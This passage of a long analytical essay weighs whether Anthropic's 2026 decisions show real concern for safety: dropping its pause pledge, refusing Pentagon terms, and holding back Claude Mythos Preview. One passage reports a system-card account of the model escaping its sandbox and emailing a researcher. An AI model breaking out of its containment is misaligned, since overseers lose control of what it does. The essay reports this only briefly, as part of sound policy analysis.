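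Karnofsky answered that such policies had never depended on responsible companies stopping alone. He pointed to the original proposal by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which let a company keep scaling if it believed its rivals' scaling was too dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of preventing it. But the proposal also required the company to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's writing from 2023 seems consistent with his later position. But Anthropic had told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally, and Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

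Chris Painter, METR's policy director, reviewed an early draft of version 3.0, according to Slashdot's summary of TIME's report. He told TIME he worried that without fixed tripwires, danger could build up slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

The amendment is weak evidence that Anthropic didn't care about harm. Anthropic announced the change before it had publicly declared any model over the next thresholds, and it accepted bad press when it could have kept the pledge and quietly decided that no model ever met the trigger. If a concerned lab in its position would have amended the pledge with probability 0.7, and an indifferent lab with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is about 0.78, which would lower an observer's confidence in Anthropic's concern from 50% to 44%. The amendment does more damage to the value of Anthropic's future pledges, because observers now know that it will rewrite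 a promise to pause when keeping it seems too great a sacrifice.

### What the change cost Anthropic

Any penalty for dropping the pledge should show up in Anthropic's sales, funding or workforce, but none of them shows an obvious loss. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. It raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May, three months after the change, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation* (2026). By the end of September, it had about 5,300 employees.

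These figures rule out a disastrous penalty but not a moderate one. If the change had cost Anthropic 2% of its third-quarter sales, or about $340 million, nobody could have detected that against growth of 45%. thezvi found even this growth disappointing, but blamed unpopular models, a data-retention problem and stronger competition from OpenAI. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon around the time it changed the policy, so any effect of the change on its reputation is hard to isolate.

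Any hidden harm from the change is most likely to be found among staff, since many people joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety. One could compare how many of them left, or how many candidates turned down offers, with a similar period before the change. Total headcount can't show this because a fast-growing company replaces people quickly. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had relied on the pledge. That might mean people didn't rely on it much, but people who regret taking a job don't always say so in public.

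Investors may even have welcomed the change. A company that has promised to stop selling new models under certain conditions is a riskier investment than one that hasn't, so backing out could bring in money even as it loses the company goodwill. The penalty for backing out might then be close to zero or even negative, and both types of lab would do it.

Meanwhile, a pause had become much more expensive. If delaying a new model by three months costs a tenth of a quarter's revenue, a delay would have cost Anthropic about $115 million in an average quarter of 2025 and $1.68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 15 times as much. A reputational penalty large enough to make the company keep its promise in 2025 could easily have been too small a year later.

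In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so in one sense it kept this promise. But it had also signed cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. It owes Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the computers. During a pause in training it could still use them to serve existing models, but earning back the money would be harder without new ones. The contracts have clear terms and heavy penalties, courts can judge whether Anthropic has kept them, and Anthropic cannot freely amend them. They push it toward releasing more models.

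### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

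Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months earlier, but OpenAI's had a clearer trigger, because outsiders can see when a rival releases a system. Anthropic, by contrast, could act on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. Each exception let the company using it decide whether the rival's safeguards were good enough. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy goes further than either exception, because it lets Anthropic cross a dangerous threshold first if it doesn't have a significant lead.

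An exception of this kind makes a lab that is indifferent to safety more willing to sign, because it no longer has to hold back after a rival has released. The signature is therefore weaker evidence that a lab cares about safety. The promise also depends on the least careful company in the industry, since one rival's release is enough to free the lab from its requirements. If a lab has five rivals, and each has an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 67%.

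The exception is easier to defend if the danger is criminal misuse than if it is loss of control, as is true of any release that follows a rival's.

### Promises to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, the labs were making a different promise, to slow down if everyone else did. On June 4, Axios reported, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, AI company employees urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. On September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the essay's three proposals: embedded evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed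 on its own only to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

A concerned lab has good reason to make its promise conditional. Suppose a lab would lose 200 by slowing down. If it slows down alone, its rivals carry on, and the little harm it prevents is worth only 40 to it. If everyone slows down, the harm prevented is worth 300 to it. The lab should refuse to slow down alone but offer to slow down with the others, even though it would gain nothing from the offer in the meantime.

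An indifferent lab may make the same offer to gain goodwill. Suppose it values the harm avoided by a joint slowdown at 20, so the slowdown would leave it 180 worse off, and supporting the idea earns it 5 in reputation. It then gains from supporting the idea if it thinks the chance of an agreement is below about 2.8% (5/180). So while nobody expects a treaty, nearly every lab can call for one. As an agreement becomes more likely, indifferent labs should start to object to the details, ask for exemptions or lobby against it, while a concerned lab keeps pushing for it. Observers will learn more from how labs respond to a bill with a real chance of passing than from anything they signed in 2026.

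The petition is weak evidence about the companies for the same reason. It is also weak evidence about OpenAI's staff. Signing could have annoyed their employer, and a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, but Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so they took little risk by signing.

A slowdown can also help a lab that is losing ground by giving it time to catch up. Amodei's essay appeared in the quarter when Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI, so a skeptic could read it as an attempt to slow a rival down. The June call fits this reading less well because it came before Anthropic's growth slowed.

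Anthropic was more guarded in its October share prospectus. After reading it closely, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not pace its own development unless the whole industry did. He also reports that Anthropic described using AI to build better AI as central to its business and warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A company can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so these statements are a more reliable guide to its plans than an essay. They are consistent with a sincere wish for a joint slowdown, but they also give investors reason not to expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

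### The Trust and the founders' share

A company can also try to bind itself by giving someone else the power to stop it. Anthropic gave some of this power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to thezvi's account of the prospectus, the Trust holds special shares that carry no right to profits but let it elect a majority of the board. Because these shares gain nothing from a profitable release, the Trust is a better judge of a pause than an ordinary shareholder.

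The Trust was slow to use its power to choose directors. TIME had reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the Trust would choose three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Obsolete found only four directors listed on the company's website. The Trust also didn't stop the board from dropping the pledge to pause. The policy required the board to consult the Trust about amendments but not to get its consent, and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously.

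The new policy gives the Trust a somewhat larger role. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely on the grounds that rivals are already creating similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is the closest Anthropic has come to having an outside judge for such decisions. However, the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could remove these powers.

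The founders have more control than the Trust. They jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares Anthropic sells to the public. Together with employees, who have votes on special matters, they can overrule the Trust. thezvi expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left. thezvi also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

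The share held by Anthropic's founders therefore protects their freedom to pause, since outside shareholders can't vote them out for giving up revenue, but it doesn't commit them to pausing, because it equally protects their freedom to release. It does make their later decisions easier to interpret, because they can't claim, as the managers of most listed companies can, that shareholders would have replaced them for holding back a profitable model. They can still cite competition from rivals and the need to pay for cloud computing as reasons for a release.

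## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms, 2026

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Dario Amodei met US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to discuss how the military could use Claude. Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his terms, and Anthropic refused. Claude was already on sale, so this time the restraint was refusing a customer's conditions rather than withholding a model.

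### The demand and the refusal

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military prototypes. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most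 of the restrictions but kept those two.

On surveillance, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he wrote that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved. He did not rule out such weapons in the future, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

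Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He described the request to allow "all lawful purposes" as common sense, and said it would stop Anthropic from jeopardizing military operations. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

If neither side wanted the prohibited uses, the dispute was mostly about who would define and enforce the limits. The government had a reasonable argument that elected leaders should decide what the military may lawfully do, and that commanders can't depend on software that might refuse an order. Anthropic worried that the government would also decide what counted as lawful. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's last offer contained legalese that would let it disregard the safeguards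 "at will".

### The ban and the two court cases

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of dangers such as sabotage or spying. He also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. On March 3 he made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

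| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling in 2026 | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the government, by 2 to 1 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against this designation and the related bans | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts despite the California ruling, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On November 18 the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it anyway.

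The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. After the ban, the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract. The appeals court majority instead concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

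The majority also accepted the concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two grounds for this concern: researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had called a potential operation a breach of its terms. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever objected to particular operations. The refusals at the agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic dealt with the problem.

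If the California court is right, Anthropic might have faced milder consequences by refusing quietly. But at the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the designation for refusing his terms, not for talking to the press, so it had to take the threat seriously whether or not it spoke out.

### What Anthropic expected to lose

The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. Spread evenly over two years, its $200 million comes to $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. All government sales made up less than 1% of revenue, according to Anthropic's October prospectus, though the ban may have lowered that share. Amodei says Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

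The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much more serious. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic would have covered Google, which has a Pentagon contract and sells Claude through its cloud service. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, described the declaration as a power play aimed at destroying Anthropic.

The refusal's value as evidence of motive depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose when Amodei announced it on February 26. By then about $140 million of the contract's maximum value remained, if the money was spread evenly. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's managers also saw a 30% chance that the wider ban would take effect and cost $3 billion in commercial sales. The expected loss was then $140 million plus $900 million, or $1.04 billion. If they thought Hegseth was probably bluffing, or that a court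 would quickly stop him, and put the chance at 2%, the expected loss was only $200 million. Most of the sacrifice may therefore have come from the risk of a ban, which the contract's price doesn't include.

Anthropic described this risk differently to different audiences. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) assured commercial customers on February 27 that the designation could not affect them outside Pentagon work. Two weeks later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked the appeals court for emergency relief, with evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Both claims could be true, since customers may leave over a ban that has no legal force. But Anthropic had reason to play down the danger to customers and emphasize it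 to judges, so neither statement reliably shows what its managers expected.

### What it actually lost

The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The change was slow enough that the military used Claude in its war against Iran after the ban. Contractors that rely on Claude still face legal risk and disruption, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

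Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters, notes that this is the company's estimate, not damages set by a court. Anthropic still grew, and investors bought its shares in November while the designation was in force. The day after trading began, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader list than the two exceptions the company describes.

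The California ruling in Anthropic's favor is one reason the damage was not worse. But it came six months after the refusal, so an observer can infer little from it about the risk the company thought it was taking.

### What Anthropic gained

The refusal won Anthropic considerable public support. On February 27, Senator Chris Coons called its two limits "commonsense policies" that vast majorities of Americans support (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). In March, 149 former judges, several technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported its request for a rehearing in October.

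These endorsements don't measure how many users or recruits Anthropic gained, and its revenue was growing for too many other reasons to isolate the refusal's effect. But the employees' brief is a sign that the refusal appealed to people Anthropic might want to hire.

Anthropic could have foreseen much of this support. Amodei had published an essay in January on the danger of AI-enabled totalitarianism, and the press had covered the dispute for weeks before he refused. As in the lab model, the expected gain from this support must be subtracted from the expected loss. A lab indifferent to surveillance and civilian deaths might well refuse for the publicity if it expected to lose $200 million. If it expected to lose $1.04 billion, it would refuse only if it thought the goodwill would be worth more than that.

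Amodei's private emails make publicity a less likely explanation. In messages exchanged with Michael from December to March, Amodei raised the same two objections he raised in public. In January he sent Michael a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed limits. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one, which a company looking for a public fight had no need to do. The government later compiled these emails for the court, so Anthropic did not choose which ones outsiders would see.

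Anthropic had also set its two limits before the demand arrived, which counts in its favor on the test of advance commitment. The limits were specific enough that a breach would be recognizable, but Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic on February 27 and announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon hours later (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. OpenAI added the surveillance clause below on March 2. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the change followed a widespread backlash.

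| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
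| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own safeguards, a cloud-only service and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

The companies' terms differ most on weapons. Anthropic's limit applies whatever the Pentagon's policy is, while OpenAI's applies only when that policy requires human control. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limit. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which a cloud-only service doesn't allow.

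The March addition brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic on surveillance. It covers the deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, the practice Amodei had warned about. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument about whether it covers large searches that pick up Americans incidentally.

OpenAI has a fair point about enforcement, since a company that runs its own safeguards may be able to stop a prohibited use, whereas Anthropic depended on the military to keep its word. But outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's safeguards work, because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract. Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates", as it reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon say this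 was a draft and that the final agreement omits the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that statement.

Google and xAI also agreed to supply the military's classified networks. Anthropic has kept refusing since then, so it passes the test of whether a lab's restraint lasts after rivals release. Its persistence is hard to explain as an attempt to deny the military a capability, because the military could now buy similar models elsewhere. More likely, Anthropic was unwilling to take part or hoped to change what the government and other labs regard as acceptable. But it had also announced that no amount of intimidation would change its position, so giving in later would have been humiliating even if it had stopped caring about the issue. The decision on February 26 is therefore better evidence of motive than the months of persistence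 that followed.

### A principle other than the one under test

The refusal can count as safety-motivated, because concern for people whom the military might watch or kill is concern about harm to others. But Anthropic said it objected to surveillance because it violates rights, and to autonomous weapons because its product isn't reliable enough yet. A lab could hold both objections without fearing that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to worry about reliability, as it did for its safeguards against biological weapons.

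Suppose a lab that cares about civil liberties would refuse such terms with probability 0.6, and a lab that doesn't would refuse with probability 0.2, regardless of whether it fears catastrophe. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3 for caring about civil liberties, which raises an observer's confidence in that trait from 50% to 75%. The refusal is evidence about fear of catastrophe only if the two concerns tend to go together. Suppose 70% of labs that fear catastrophe care about civil liberties, compared with 40% of other labs. Then a lab that fears catastrophe would refuse with probability 0.48 (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2), and one that doesn't would refuse with probability 0.36. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, which raises confidence that the lab fears catastrophe from 50% to 57%.

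The two concerns are probably linked at Anthropic. In his January essay Amodei treated surveillance and autonomous weapons as possible routes to totalitarianism, which he would presumably count as a catastrophe. But the fear of what governments might do with AI that obeys them is different from the fear that a model will escape human control or help a terrorist make a virus, and a lab could have either one without the other.

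Anthropic kept its limits on military use in the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause. Keeping the limits meant losing a contract and risking a wider ban, while keeping the pledge could, in Karnofsky's view, have meant a halt lasting years. Because the consequences differed, the two decisions don't show that Anthropic cared more about surveillance than about catastrophe.

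## The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and that the damage could be severe if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users.

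Outsiders can judge this case better than the delay of the first Claude in 2022. They knew about the restraint while it lasted, some of them used the model, and Anthropic published its prices.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic first has models of the Mythos class |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected partners only |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
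| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners |
| June 12 | A US export order leads Anthropic to shut off both models |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces that the government has lifted the controls |

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the February date in an October list of decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. By his account, the public waited four months. Any lab would have spent some of that time on testing and preparation, so the clearest period of restraint is the nine weeks between the April announcement and the June release.

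### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic gave partners access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

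Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

Anthropic said in April that it wanted to offer Mythos-class models to all its users once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less risky model.

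No earlier pledge required Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic wrote in the system card that a large increase in capabilities had led to the decision. A commenter in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes another passage, in which Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This rules out fear of breaking a promise as the motive, but it also means the decision does poorly on the test of advance commitment.

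### Evidence for the danger

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that developers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but it lets anyone confirm later that the document has not changed. When Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, outsiders can check that it knew about the flaw in April. Publishing hashes has almost no downside for an honest lab, but a lab that had invented its findings would eventually be caught.

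The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

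These success rates need a baseline, because the added danger depends on what attackers could already do with models on sale. Anthropic's announcement compared Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym, a test that uses weaknesses in real software, only with that of Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the scores as 83.1% and 66.6%. But OpenAI later reported 79.0% for GPT-5.4, an older model of its own that was available for comparison in April. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 is about 4 points, compared with 16.5 over Opus 4.6.

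Each lab ran CyberGym itself, so even this comparison is rough. In AISI's network simulation, where one tester ran all the models, GPT-5.4 did no better than Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of both. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also found significant advances, but reported a notable jump already in Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Anthropic has since found that its public models can also build some exploits when it turns off their safeguards, though fewer than Mythos Preview.

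Mythos Preview was therefore a working product with dangerous abilities, even if the announcement overstated its lead on some tests. This largely rules out the explanation that Anthropic was hiding a failure. In the thezvi blog post *Claude Mythos*, Zvi acknowledged taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but reasoned that a false claim would "quickly and obviously backfire" because leading technology and security companies were using the model. This is a good argument that the danger was real but a weaker one about motive, because a lab can give an accurate warning mainly to attract attention.

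### Chips and prices

One week after the announcement, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was a cover story for a shortage of computing capacity. The newsletter offered no direct evidence, but it reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, more than three times its level at the end of 2025. A company growing that fast will probably struggle to find enough chips, and Anthropic had just made a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing capacity.

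In June, Anthropic openly rationed Fable 5. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra for it until there was enough capacity to include it again. The capacity shortage was probably at least as bad in April, when Mythos Preview was the only model of this class that Anthropic offered and cost more than twice as much per token as Fable 5. Anthropic might therefore have kept Mythos Preview out of its ordinary subscriptions even if the model had posed no danger.

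A shortage of chips is a good explanation for the small scale of the release, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose security teams. Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone, at a price high enough to keep demand within its capacity. Instead it gave away up to $100 million of usage to organizations that would look for flaws.

The price of Mythos Preview is weak evidence that Anthropic was exploiting exclusivity. *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, a post on LessWrong, lists Opus at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of Mythos Preview, but a larger model costs more to run, and the credits covered much of what the first users would have paid. The June prices are better evidence, and they suggest that Anthropic was not exploiting exclusivity. It charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and the same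 for Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions and was available only to vetted partners. A company trying to profit from exclusivity would have charged those partners more. By November the restricted model, now Mythos 5.2, cost $8 and $40.

The free credits may still have served a commercial purpose, since some of the partners are among the world's largest software buyers and could become big customers. A company looking only for big customers would have had little reason to include open-source maintainers, but one that also wanted to look generous could have added them at little cost.

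Price may also explain the limited release. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. If Mythos Preview was too expensive to sell widely, Anthropic may have lost little by waiting for a cheaper successor.

### Attention and secrecy

The announcement does badly on the test of publicity without marketing benefit. Anthropic wrote that the model scored higher than any other yet developed on a variety of coding tests. The system card included a story about a researcher who was eating a sandwich in a park when he learned, from an email the model sent him, that it had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the risks. Seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic raised funding at a $965 billion valuation.

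Some publicity was necessary for companies outside the program to prepare for attacks by similar models. But the program did not need a public launch to start, since many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic could also have warned the public without boasting about the model's coding scores.

Releasing the strongest model on the market would also have attracted attention, so a desire for attention doesn't fully explain withholding it. A lab indifferent to safety would have to believe that withholding the model would impress investors more than selling it. Because Anthropic's sales were growing so fast, outsiders can't tell how much of its higher valuation came from the warning, or whether a release would have raised the valuation further.

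Secrecy is harder to rule out as a motive for the limited release. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for generating data, so the model could speed up Anthropic's work while most of its rivals could not use it. Rivals also could not "distill" the model by training a competing one on its answers. Anthropic cared about distillation, since Fable 5 switches to a weaker model when it detects an attempt. The company said it was worried about copying in authoritarian countries and about copies without safeguards, but protection from distillation would also benefit a lab that cared only about its lead.

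Anthropic gave the model to Google, a direct competitor, and to Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own models. Anthropic's terms may have prevented them from studying it freely, but a lab that mainly wanted secrecy would be unlikely to share the model with them first. Such a lab would also have had little reason to announce the model or publish a 244-page description of it. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by delaying the release. He was referring to the lead that customers could see, and Anthropic may well have kept its internal advantage.

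### An estimate of the revenue forgone

With chips scarce, the loss from holding back Mythos Preview is the extra amount it would have earned on chips that were serving older models. At a run rate of $30 billion a year, Anthropic took in roughly $5 billion over the nine weeks from April 7 to June 9. The loss is then approximately

$5 billion × share of chips moved to Mythos × extra revenue per chip

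The shares and premiums in the table are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

| Case | Share of chips moved | Extra revenue per chip | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | $50 million |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | $450 million |
| High | 50% | 100% | $2.5 billion |

In the middle case, Mythos Preview would have brought in $1.95 billion, but $1.5 billion of that would have replaced sales of older models, leaving a loss of $450 million. Someone who ignored the chip shortage would count the full $1.95 billion and overstate the loss by a factor of more than four. Charging five times as much per token does not bring in five times as much per chip, because the larger model probably needs more chips to produce each token. If Mythos Preview earned no more per chip than Opus, Anthropic lost nothing on general sales.

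The credits add to the loss. If Anthropic set its prices in proportion to running costs, it could have earned about $100 million by selling Opus usage on the chips that served the $100 million of free usage. That is an upper limit for these nine weeks, since some partners may have used their credits later.

The estimate leaves out customers who switched to a rival and never came back, which would raise the loss, and the benefit of using the model internally, which would lower it. It also ignores growth during the nine weeks. Even so, the middle figure is small compared with what attention could be worth. A 0.05% rise in Anthropic's May valuation would be worth about $480 million. A lab indifferent to safety might well accept such a loss if it expected the warning to impress investors even slightly more than a release would. The size of the loss is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's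 motive unless the true figure was near the top of the range.

### The weeks after GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on April 23 and to developers the next day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* allow a comparison with Mythos Preview. By then, AISI had tested both the first version of Anthropic's model and a later one.

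| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step attack | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts (first version) and 6 of 10 (later version) | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI's second simulation | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts (later version) | No completion reported |
| CyberGym, each lab's own figure | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| General access | None | Paying ChatGPT users, then developers |
| Price per million tokens (input, output) | $25, $125 | $5, $30 |

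Two equally capable models making ten attempts each would differ by at least as much as 6 successes to 3 about 37% of the time. The results on the 32-step attack therefore don't clearly show that the later version of Mythos Preview was more capable than GPT-5.5, though the second simulation suggests it was.

Anthropic kept its model from the public for 47 days while a rival sold a roughly comparable one. Waiting also became more expensive, because Anthropic's customers had some reason to switch, though not an overwhelming one. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was selling at the time, by 82.7% to 69.4% on a test of command-line work, but Opus 4.7 won by 64.3% to 58.6% on a test of repairing real code.

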